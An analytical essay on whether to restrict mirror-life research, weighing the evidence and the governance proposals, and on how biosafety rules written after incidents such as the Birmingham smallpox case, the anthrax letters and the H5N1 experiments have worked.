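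### What chemists can and cannot make

Chemists have made mirror-image DNA and RNA about a thousand units long. They have also made large, working mirror proteins, including enzymes that copy mirror-image DNA, as Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) note in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*. Several short mirror-image strands are in clinical trials as drugs, including one for brain cancer and leukaemia, according to Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*. Drug developers like mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them only mildly. Zhu accepts that the same properties could make some mirror organisms harmful.

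Nobody is close to making a mirror cell, and nobody has made a mirror ribosome, the machine that would build its proteins. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to synthesise the longest single mirror protein chain reported by September 2025, a fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying to make a much simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and was still years from success. Biologists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell, for which they can take the parts from living cells.

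Glickstein (2026) estimates in RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. Two of the 38 scientists give the same range in Think Global Health, so RAND's figure may not be an independent estimate. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) suggest in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten that time. They know of nobody now pursuing mirror bacteria.

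### The December 2024 warning as evidence

The 38 scientists published a short article in *Science* and a separate 299-page technical report. Their main claims rest on very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror proteins provoke weak immune responses | They resisted cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies | Experiment, on separate molecules |
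| A mirror bacterium could live without chiral food | Ordinary *E. coli* can | Experiment, on ordinary bacteria |
| Containment can fail | Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories | Experience |
| Mirror bacteria would get into the body | Ordinary bacteria do so routinely | Analogy |
| They could spread through nature | Invasive species with few predators do | Analogy |
| Natural viruses could not infect them | The two kinds of genetic machinery are incompatible | Inference in one step |
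| They could kill many kinds of animal and plant | All of the immune and nutritional evidence above | Inference in several steps |
| Countermeasures could not stop a global spread | Nobody could apply them to every ecosystem | Judgement |

The experiments are informative, but none of them involved a mirror cell. The critics' best scientific objection is that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune reaction than a mirror protein does by itself, as Zhu argues. A bacterium's surface carries many different molecules, and the immune system needs to recognise only some of them. Glycans, the complex carbohydrates found on cells, exist in both left- and right-handed forms in nature, and the immune system can recognise both. The objection is a good one, but nobody has measured how much protection such a reaction would give.

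*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was also not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Hand then looked at the steps that come before antibodies and found that several of them depend on chiral receptors and proteins. If those steps do not trigger antibody production, the ability to make the right antibody is of little use.

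David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and one of the 38, described the worst case in a lecture covered by The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025). If mirror bacteria were common in the environment, he said, living things would face a constant risk of fatal infection, and many species might die out.

For the prediction of mass death to be right, a mirror bacterium would have to enter hosts, find food, evade immune detection and do serious damage in many species, while also surviving between hosts. Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is less certain than any one step, and Adamala and colleagues express different degrees of confidence in different claims. They write that mirror bacteria "would" resist viruses, would "likely" evade many immune defences and "may" resist predators. They say only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial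 fraction of plant and animal species. Michael Kay, a biochemist among the 38, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

But their recommendation does not depend on the worst case, because a mirror bacterium that infected fewer species and survived in only some ecosystems could still do irreversible harm. The benefits of building one are also small, since its main use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. WHO likewise sees few foreseeable benefits. With so little to gain, even a modest chance of catastrophe justifies not building one. The same reasoning would not justify stopping work on mirror drugs, and Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on it.

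They also considered whether researchers could make a mirror bacterium safe, for example by making it depend on a nutrient not found in nature. They concluded that such safeguards could fail through evolution or human error, and that someone else could remove them. This is among the paper's more convincing claims. Anyone who knew how to make a mirror bacterium with these safeguards would also know most of what is needed to make one without them.

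### Who has checked the warning

The people who developed the hypothesis tried hard to disprove it. Around 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists had met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present, according to John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended. The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells.

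In the same year, Kevin Esvelt, the gene drive researcher, began to study the risks with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been collecting research on catastrophic biological dangers. Esvelt took his worries to Relman in February 2022, hoping Relman would tell him he had missed something. Relman consulted leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists in the same hope. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Glass, who had spent much of 20 years on synthetic cells, told Ornes that the longer they went through the arguments, the more he "started feeling ill". Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, now argues against the work it paid for.

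This comes close to the hostile expert review that a hypothesis should undergo before anyone sets up a procedure for it. Several of the reviewers stood to lose their own research programmes if the hypothesis held up. The 38 signatures are weaker evidence than the fact that some experts changed their minds, because those who remained unconvinced would not have signed, and we can't tell from the signatures how many of them there were.

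The episode also supports the case for some kind of early review. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), a former mirror-cell researcher at the University of Minnesota, replying to Evans and colleagues, writes that the team had nothing in place to warn it of dangers outside its expertise. If the funder had sent the 2019 proposal to one immunologist and one ecologist, it might have heard the objection five years earlier.

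Fewer outsiders have examined the analysis than the number of statements suggests. According to a commentary by Cuéllar and colleagues, Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined it in 2025 and supported its key findings. Relman co-wrote the commentary, so this account comes partly from someone with a stake in the result. But the committee had no part in the original paper, and its agreement is the best outside support the warning has.

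The US National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025 but reached no verdict. The workshop was requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee consists of 11 of the *Science* authors. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) collects points made by individual speakers and stresses that they are not a consensus. One speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views on the threat varied. Another thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. Speakers were more comfortable with mirror molecules, which one said offer significant benefits and few risks.

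Participants at a British roundtable in January 2025 had also said that research on mirror components needs to be clearly separated from research on self-replicating mirror organisms (Government Office for Science, 2025). WHO calls catastrophic harm from mirror life plausible, but its explanation largely follows the 2024 paper. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) take the experts' assessment seriously and base their strategy on it. These endorsements show that careful organisations find the warning credible, but they add little to the evidence for it because they mostly rest on the same analysis.

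### Research that could bring the danger nearer

More research, the usual remedy when experts disagree about a risk, could increase the risk from mirror life. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026), written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, points out that many apparent gaps in knowledge are also the technical barriers that prevent anyone from making a mirror organism. A government that paid scientists to fill every gap would be helping to create the organism whose risks it wanted to assess. Research could also give false reassurance and so encourage someone to make one.

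The evidence dilemma over AI is mainly about time. With mirror life, some of the evidence is itself dangerous to collect.

Fady and colleagues respond by looking for research that would help people prepare for mirror life without making it easier to create. They separate this from "dual-use research of concern", which others could easily turn to harm. The table applies this distinction to some of the questions that the centre and the National Academies' speakers have raised.

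| Question | Does answering it require progress towards a mirror cell? |
|---|---|
| Do immune cells react to the mirror molecules that chemists already make? | No |
| Would existing antibiotics work on mirror versions of their targets? | No, if researchers use computer simulations |
| Which microbes and viruses live in soil and seawater now? | No |
| How well would a mirror ribosome work? | Yes |
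| How would mirror organisms evolve in a laboratory? | Yes, because someone would first have to make them |

Researchers have started on the safer questions. Ireland describes simulations by the centre suggesting that few existing antibiotics would be effective against mirror bacteria. The evidence that the immune system would miss them is less certain, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland that scientists should check this next. Fady thinks it "shouldn't be hard" for anyone with a laboratory and funding, and the centre has a list of suitable questions and offers grants to study them. Adamala and colleagues also want research on immune responses and on ways to detect mirror bacteria, provided that the work is open and international and that nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key precursors.

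All of the safe experiments are proxy tests, and they are better at confirming the danger than at ruling it out. If immune cells ignored one mirror molecule after another, the warning would become much more credible. A strong reaction would weaken the case for lethal infection in the species tested, but would leave open what happens in plants, in insects (which have no adaptive immune system) and in the sea. Reassurance would require evidence from several fields, and scientists would still have to extrapolate from molecules to a living cell.

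The tests are still worth running. The immune experiment is cheap, it bears on the most disputed step in the argument, and both supporters and critics of a halt say they want the answer. It seems odd that, two years after the warning, people have held many meetings about mirror life but, as far as the published debate shows, have run few experiments.

### What would change people's minds

Mirror life meets four of the five conditions for a review procedure fairly comfortably. It has a stated mechanism and real precursors, people who wanted to refute it have tried and failed, and the harm could be irreversible. The fifth condition is a finding that would make proponents give up the hypothesis, and positions on this differ a great deal. Some parties state the finding outright, but for UNESCO's bioethics committee and RAND it has to be inferred from their reasoning.

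| Party | Wants now | Would change course on |
|---|---|---|
| Adamala and colleagues | No mirror organisms and no research aimed at making them | Compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells | Evidence of safety, since the moratorium is a precaution |
| Kalra and colleagues (RAND) | Prevention, starting with restraint by the United States and China | A refutation of the experts' assessment |
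| Evans and colleagues | No mirror bacteria, and a possible stop at the mirror ribosome for now | For the ribosome, a finding that the benefits justify the risks |
| Gillum and colleagues (Arizona State workshop) | Review at agreed scientific milestones | The evidence available at each milestone |
| Zhu | Voluntary limits, with no halt to work on mirror molecules | The first self-replicating cell built from ordinary parts |

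"Compelling evidence" is a real but vague condition. It would help if Adamala and colleagues said which results would count, such as a strong immune response to mirror molecules in a given range of species. According to Ireland, participants at the Spirit of Asilomar, a 2025 biotechnology conference, signed a similar statement opposing the creation of mirror life until researchers have convincing evidence that the dangers are not severe. American and Chinese experts go further in a joint statement published by NTI (2026), writing that such organisms should "never" be created. That wording supports a permanent ban and can't serve as a test of a hypothesis, because no finding could satisfy it.

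Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, warned the National Academies' workshop about this problem. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human genome editing advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", but never defined that term. In Charo's view, a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled call for prohibition. Charo also noted that UNESCO has no means of enforcing the moratorium its committee proposed.

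The UNESCO moratorium would restrict very little research today, because it applies to making mirror cells, which nobody can do and nobody is known to be attempting. Fady considers a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life "completely uncontroversial as a starting point" and is disappointed that major scientific bodies have not adopted one. Funders have moved faster than those bodies. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropies have said they will not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe, and US policy now bars federal funding for it. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

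Kalra and colleagues want much more than a funding rule. They argue that adaptive governance, in which rules tighten as knowledge grows, offers little protection because there are few reliable early warnings. Reacting afterwards would be worse, they argue, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to commit clearly to not making mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. They advise against secrecy, which they think would fail anyway and would make rivals suspicious. They also want work on laws and treaties to start immediately, because these take years.

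China matters most to this plan, and Zhu, one of the leading makers of mirror molecules, works in Hangzhou. An American strategy of restraint will have trouble if scientists in Zhu's position don't accept it. The disagreement over where to draw the line therefore has practical consequences, even among people who all oppose making a mirror bacterium.

### Decision points and evidence gates

Evans and colleagues try to draw that line. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also signed the *Science* paper, and all five agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They object that the paper gives too little guidance on which precursor research may continue. Scientists could read it as allowing everything up to the last easy step, or as forbidding anything that might one day help. The second reading would rule out almost all biochemistry, because all of it produces knowledge that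 a mirror-life project could use.

Evans and colleagues propose decision points at which research stops while scientists and the public reassess it. A good decision point must be clear enough that everyone can tell whether a laboratory has passed it, and it must mark a difference that people care about. The line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that descendants inherit meets both conditions, and Evans and colleagues say it has held for 50 years. A rule that allows gene editing only for "serious" diseases is weak, because people will disagree about whether deafness or extreme shortness counts.

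They suggest that the mirror ribosome, one of the five decision points they discuss, could be the prohibited step for now. It is easy to recognise, and a viable mirror cell could not exist without one. Prohibiting the earlier step of building an ordinary ribosome from scratch would block useful research that has nothing to do with mirror life. A later limit, such as one that allowed mirror cells that cannot reproduce outside the laboratory, would leave very little to prevent a careless or malicious person from causing a disaster.

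The mirror ribosome is also the step where a ban would sacrifice a benefit, since the ribosome could, as Zhu points out, speed up the discovery of mirror-image drugs. Adamala told Ornes that once mirror ribosomes existed, the remaining path to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward, while Zhu sees a fundamental gap between the two. The National Academies' speakers listed this disagreement as an open question. Unfortunately, the question falls on the dangerous side of Fady and colleagues' division, because the obvious way to answer it is to make the ribosome and continue.

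A senior physical scientist at RAND replied to Evans and colleagues that decision points work only for people who follow the rules. Someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could not do the long and expensive foundational research alone, but could use the results if respectable laboratories published them. On this view, research has to stop early enough that nobody could finish making a mirror organism alone, even if this means losing some useful science. The argument supports stopping at the ribosome or earlier. It also means that a committee reviewing a project should consider both whether the applicants can be trusted and how much the published result would help an outsider.

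Participants at the Arizona State workshop, which brought about 125 people to Washington in October 2025, suggested a looser system. Gillum and colleagues report rough agreement that work on mirror molecules should continue under existing safety rules, and that attempts to build self-replicating mirror organisms should face heavy scrutiny, if not a ban. For the "yellow zone" in between, which includes mirror ribosomes, participants suggested "evidence gates", predefined milestones that would each trigger a review. Reviewers would decide whether work could continue based on the evidence available when a laboratory reached the milestone, whereas the stop that Evans and colleagues suggest would prohibit further work by default.

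The workshop's polls suggest that decision would be hard. When asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% of participants said they did not know, 3% chose "slightly risky", 27% "moderately risky", and 34% "very" or "extremely" risky. Nobody chose "not risky at all". Only 27% wanted to prohibit, at this stage, research explicitly aimed at making mirror organisms, while 31% opposed prohibition and 42% were unsure. Gillum and colleagues nevertheless list it as a point of consensus that efforts to make such organisms should not proceed. The poll does not show such a consensus, though the discussion may have changed some minds during the day.

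The same participants were much surer about regulation. About 80% said that governments should already be considering it, and only 6% disagreed. Many participants worked in biosafety or oversight, so they may be more inclined than most people to see rules as useful. Still, a large group could not say how dangerous mirror life was but wanted governments to start considering regulation anyway. It is reasonable to hold both views if the first measures are mild.

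### The case against a halt

Zhu objects to restricting basic research because of such a distant danger, arguing that if mirror life justifies a moratorium, so do all sorts of other possibilities in biology, chemistry, physics and computer science. This objection has less force against mirror life than against most of those possibilities, because few of them have such definite precursors or have persuaded so many of their own researchers of the danger. Zhu also says it would have been premature to ban molecular cloning long before anyone made recombinant insulin. But geneticists did pause some of that work until they agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in 1975, and the pause did not prevent the development of recombinant insulin.

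Other sceptics doubt the danger itself or its urgency. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that harm from mirror organisms was about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He still wants more study, and he told the National Academies' workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that the risks are worth considering but that "we should not restrict research too early". One expert interviewed in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) does not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a good reason not to panic, but it does not show that a mirror organism would be harmless if someone made one.

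Zhu's position is more moderate than the title of the *Nature* article, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, might suggest. Zhu would prohibit molecules and organisms of either handedness that could endanger health or the environment, and has joined more than a dozen other researchers in drawing up voluntary limits. Zhu's proposed checkpoint for legal restrictions is the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to write rules, and they would know more by then. Zhu declares competing interests in the article, and restrictions on mirror ribosomes would affect Zhu's own laboratory, but the proposed checkpoint has the advantage of being an event that anyone could recognise.

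Kalra and colleagues would probably answer that the interval might be too short. The main disagreement is about how long it would take to get from an ordinary synthetic cell to a mirror one, and nobody has a good estimate. Zhu's checkpoint would protect useful research at little risk if this took 15 years, but if it took three, governments that began drafting rules at the checkpoint might easily finish too late, as regulators did with CRISPR gene drives.

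Governments could reduce that risk by writing the law now and having it take effect at the checkpoint. Laboratories would lose nothing in the meantime, and legislators would not have to start from scratch under pressure. The arrangement would fail if somebody made a mirror cell before anyone had made an ordinary one. Zhu sees too little evidence that this is feasible, but Adamala and colleagues think it is plausible, so a ban on making mirror organisms would have to apply from the start.

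## How rules written after incidents have worked in biological research

Most of the safety rules that biologists already follow were written after something had gone wrong, so a law against mirror organisms written before anyone could make one would be unusual. Four cases from Britain and the United States give some idea of how well writing rules after incidents has worked. Three of them began with an accident or a crime. The fourth, the influenza experiments of 2011, is a useful comparison because nothing escaped and nobody was hurt.

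| Event | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox escapes from a London laboratory, April 1973 | Expert group to approve laboratories, on a voluntary basis, November 1975 | 2 years 7 months |
| Smallpox infection in Birmingham, August 1978 | Dangerous Pathogens Regulations, 1981 | About 3 years |
| Mail-order plague bacteria, May 1995 | Registration for anyone sending or receiving listed pathogens, April 1997 | 1 year 11 months |
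| Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | Criminal law on possession, October 2001; law on registration and security checks, June 2002 | Weeks; about 8 months |
| H5N1 influenza made to spread between ferrets, announced September 2011 | Policy on dual-use research, March 2012 | 6 months |
| Accidents at US government laboratories, mid-2014 | Funding pause, October 2014; review framework, December 2017 | About 4 months; about 3½ years |

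Governments moved fastest when they could use powers they already had, such as criminal law or control over grants. Detailed safety rules mostly took two or three years.

### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school, fell ill on 11 August 1978 and died of smallpox a month later. The last natural case had been in Somalia the previous October, and WHO was about to certify that the disease was gone. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Shooter, who headed the government's inquiry, had "no doubt" that the strain came from that laboratory, but could not establish how it had reached Parker (*Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, 1980).

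Britain introduced rules to contain dangerous pathogens after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and two people died. An official committee produced an interim safety code within about two months, and a working party then wrote a fuller one. From November 1975, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, a panel of experts, advised the health department on which laboratories could handle the most dangerous organisms. Laboratories took part voluntarily.

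DPAG's inspector spent half a day in Birmingham in February 1976. Nobody was working in the smallpox room then, and the inspector did not check the laboratory against the code's detailed list. The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing facilities. DPAG recommended approval anyway, partly because Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, had a reputation for care, and partly because other laboratories had long worked safely with smallpox in worse conditions. Bedson then took on heavy teaching and administrative duties and left the experiments to a PhD student who was not among the four people named to the inspector. Nobody told DPAG about this change. In early summer 1978 the laboratory was hurrying to examine 22 more strains before its smallpox work ended that December. WHO inspectors visited in May and found that the laboratory fell short of WHO standards, but WHO did not tell the British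 health department.

Shooter concluded that no virus would have escaped if the laboratory had followed the interim code and its own safety rules. If so, the lessons drawn from the London escape were adequate, and the failure was in inspection and enforcement. Shooter recommended compulsory notification, annual reviews and a checklist for inspectors. According to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, the government replaced DPAG with a committee that included employers and employees as well as scientists. The government also made regulations the same year.

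Some smallpox virus went undetected despite the regulations. By April 1986, an ampoule had been found at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, where the 1973 escape had begun. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1986), the government responded with a letter reminding laboratories of the rules.

### Mail-order plague and the anthrax letters

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a large supplier of microbes. He used false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The supplier's staff became suspicious when he called to complain that the parcel was late, and police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited acquiring them. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud and got 18 months' probation, according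 to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

A federal review then found that rules restricted access to dangerous plant and animal pathogens, but no similar rules covered pathogens that threaten people. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee that designed the response, describes it in *Pathogen Security*. Congress passed a law in April 1996, and a year later anyone sending or receiving one of 42 "select agents" (listed pathogens and toxins) had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

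The new rule closed the gap that Harris had used, but it did not apply to a laboratory that already had a pathogen and never moved it. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people ill and killed five of them. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain, and the CDC's list was probably incomplete. Within weeks Congress made it a crime to possess such agents without a peaceful purpose. In June 2002 Congress required laboratories to register the select agents they held and submit the names of everyone with access for a security check.

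The spores in the 2001 anthrax letters had presumably come from a federal laboratory, and security checks are better at keeping out strangers than at detecting a trusted employee who turns dangerous. The government began adding safeguards against insiders, such as ongoing assessment of staff, only after an executive order in July 2010, nearly nine years after the letters.

### The H5N1 experiments of 2011

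Two research teams, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations might let the virus spread this way in nature. Influenza researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people, so the experiments showed that the altered virus could spread between mammals but gave only indirect evidence that it could spread between humans.

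Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the results led to a year-long moratorium on such work. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment, including any that made an agent easier to transmit. A demonstration triggered this rule, which came sooner than most of the post-incident rules and without anyone having died first.

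The policy was also mild. By 2014 Kawaoka had government approval for more H5N1 transmission studies, according to NPR (2014). The policy covered the virus that had caused the alarm but no coronaviruses, although SARS had killed hundreds of people in 2003. Rule-makers can fit a rule too closely to a demonstration, as they can to an accident.

### The 2014 accidents, the pause and the framework

*A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a New York Times article from December 2017, describes three lapses at US government laboratories in 2014. The CDC accidentally exposed workers to anthrax and sent a deadly influenza virus to a laboratory that had asked for a harmless one. Old vials of smallpox also turned up in a freezer at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*, an article in The Scientist, reports that reviewers found no single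 person had been responsible for the storage space.

On 17 October 2014 the government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. None of the three lapses had involved such an experiment. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) explained that the accidents had made officials reassess the risks and benefits of work on viruses that could cause a pandemic. The reasoning is fair, because people who mishandle anthrax could also mishandle an enhanced influenza virus, with far worse results. But the pause was largely pre-emptive, because the accidents led the government to act on a different kind of danger, which scientists had been arguing about since 2011.

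HHS expected the review to take 12 months, and it took 38. The resulting framework of December 2017 applied to proposals expected to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning agents altered to become more contagious or virulent and able to cause a pandemic. Proposals had to meet eight criteria, one of which was that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward", but said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that researchers could always meet this criterion by choosing a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets.

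The framework led to three reviews in its first five years, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Few scientists may have proposed such work, but the US Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) also found gaps that may have let research escape review. Funders had to refer any project "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen, a phrase that was still vague after three years of deliberation. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that GAO asked HHS to develop a standard for it.

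### What rule-makers gain by waiting for an incident

An incident does not always reveal what failed before rules are written, although the usual argument for waiting assumes that it will. The plague case did reveal the failure, because Harris had left a trail of forms and telephone calls. In Birmingham, investigators were sure of the source of the infection but not of its route. Magistrates dismissed a prosecution of the university, which disputed much of Shooter's account. In the anthrax case, Congress passed both laws years before investigators traced the spores to a federal laboratory.

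A strong public mandate, the second advantage, can therefore undermine the first, because public pressure can push a law through Congress in weeks, before the investigation is over. Incidents also don't always produce a mandate. In 1966 smallpox infected 73 people in the West Midlands, and the first was probably a photographer in the department where Parker later worked. Shooter found no evidence that the university had held a formal inquiry. The two deaths in 1973 led only to a voluntary system.

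When there is a mandate for a rule, the people who have to follow it can support it too. Morse cites a survey in which 93.4% of investigators agreed that select agents should be regulated, though they had specific complaints.

The 1997 rule best supports the claim that rules written after incidents can be precise. It was written to correct a definite failure. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 members to comment on the draft, and the final version included many of their suggestions. Congress had also required that the rule keep pathogens available for legitimate research. But the rule's precision was also its weakness. Because it covered transfers, it gave the FBI an incomplete list when the bureau needed to know who possessed anthrax.

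### What they lose

Eight people died in the events that led to these rules: two after the London escape, Parker, and five from the anthrax letters. That is few for three decades of dangerous work, and both luck and preparation helped. Health officials in Birmingham traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's contacts so quickly that only one other person, Parker's mother, caught the disease, and she recovered. That response relied on an existing smallpox vaccine. No vaccine would be ready for a newly engineered virus, and a mirror bacterium might spread beyond one city before anyone could learn from the outbreak.

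The plague purchase and the ferret experiments injured nobody, yet both led to rules. Waiting to write rules is therefore tolerable for dangers that usually produce near misses or safe demonstrations before disasters, but it is a poor policy where the first event may be a disaster.

The complaint that such rules fit only the last incident is largely true of the select agent programme. Officials regulated transfers after a fraudulent order, possession after an attack with spores they could not trace, and insiders after the evidence pointed to an insider. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls this pattern "whoops then fix" and argues that each round gives responsibility to whichever agency is most convenient, until dozens of agencies are involved and nobody coordinates them. The 2014 pause, by contrast, would have prevented none of the accidents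 that prompted it, because it did not cover the handling of anthrax or samples forgotten in freezers.

The pause also provides the clearest example of overreach. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, an influenza researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told government advisers that the stop-work order she received also covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation. WGBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) quotes her as saying this "really concerns me from a public health standpoint". The following month, HHS wrote that surveillance should continue unless it involved making a virus more dangerous. The government eventually exempted 10 of the 21 paused projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Either the original pause covered too many projects or the government exempted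 too many. Critics such as Lipsitch, who would refuse most of this work, would presumably say it exempted too many.

Overreach in the select agent rules lasted longer. From 2005 the rules imposed the same controls on every listed agent, although some are much less suitable as weapons than others. The 2010 executive order created a top tier, and officials assigned 13 agents to it. The specific changes Morse lists all add duties for that tier, so the reform may have done little for scientists working on the other agents.

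### The cost to research

The best evidence on how the 2002 law affected research output comes from a study led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, which counted papers per million dollars of funding before and after the law. Morse reports the figures. The researchers used the third organism in the table, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, as a control because it is a common bacterium that the rules do not cover.

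| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The control shows that papers were becoming more expensive anyway. After dividing by the control's increase, the cost per paper still rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for this research grew after the attacks, and Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or for the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The annual number of papers on the two agents rose markedly, so the data show a loss of efficiency but not a shrinking field.

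About 40% of the researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research funds for security upgrades. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that clearance to enter its top-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months to enter the lower-security laboratory where they train for it. Hensley's group had also spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The army adds its own requirements, so the national rules explain only part of these delays.

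Nobody seems to have made a similar calculation for the 2014 pause. Kawaoka warned at the time that delays would slow work on vaccines and antivirals. When the pause ended, he told CIDRAP that his group had been studying mutations in a system without live virus and would now propose testing them in the virus itself. For this group, the pause postponed some experiments but let safer work continue.

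Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss during 3,412 transfers. It is impossible to say how much of an improvement this was because, as CDC notes in its history of the programme, no federal requirement to report transfers existed before the rules.

### COVID-19 and rules without an agreed cause

The COVID-19 pandemic put more pressure on governments to regulate virus research than all four cases together, but people still disagree about whether the virus passed to humans from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. American politicians and advisers acted before this was settled. In 2020 Congress ordered the GAO study that criticised the 2017 framework. In January 2023 the government's biosecurity advisory board proposed extending the framework to pathogens that are only moderately transmissible or virulent, according to the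 Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The dispute also contributed to the policy of July 2026, which ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

A disputed cause weakens the case for some of these measures more than others. If the virus came from wildlife, a ban on enhancing viruses in laboratories would not have prevented the outbreak, and a ban that interfered with surveillance could make the next virus harder to detect. If it came from a laboratory, the cause might have been sample collection, poor containment or deliberate modification, and each would call for a different rule.

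Whatever its origin, the pandemic showed that a virus that kills only a small share of those it infects can still kill millions if it spreads easily. This supports the advisory board's wider definition, because a framework that concentrated on agents both highly lethal and highly contagious could have missed an experiment producing something like the COVID-19 virus. But it is not evidence of how often laboratories leak, so it cannot by itself justify a ban.

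The Birmingham inquiry is one example of how to write rules when the cause of an incident is uncertain. Shooter did not know whether the virus had travelled through a duct, along a corridor or on somebody's clothes, and recommended inspections and notification that would help in every case. After COVID-19, the equivalent would be measures worth having under either explanation of the pandemic's origin, such as prompt reporting of infections among laboratory staff.

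### Incidents that never happened

All four cases are on record because an incident occurred. When an early rule prevents an incident, there is no victim, inquiry or newspaper story, so a history of incidents will include the failures of early rules but few of their successes. This is the main reason not to conclude from these cases that regulation can only follow an accident.

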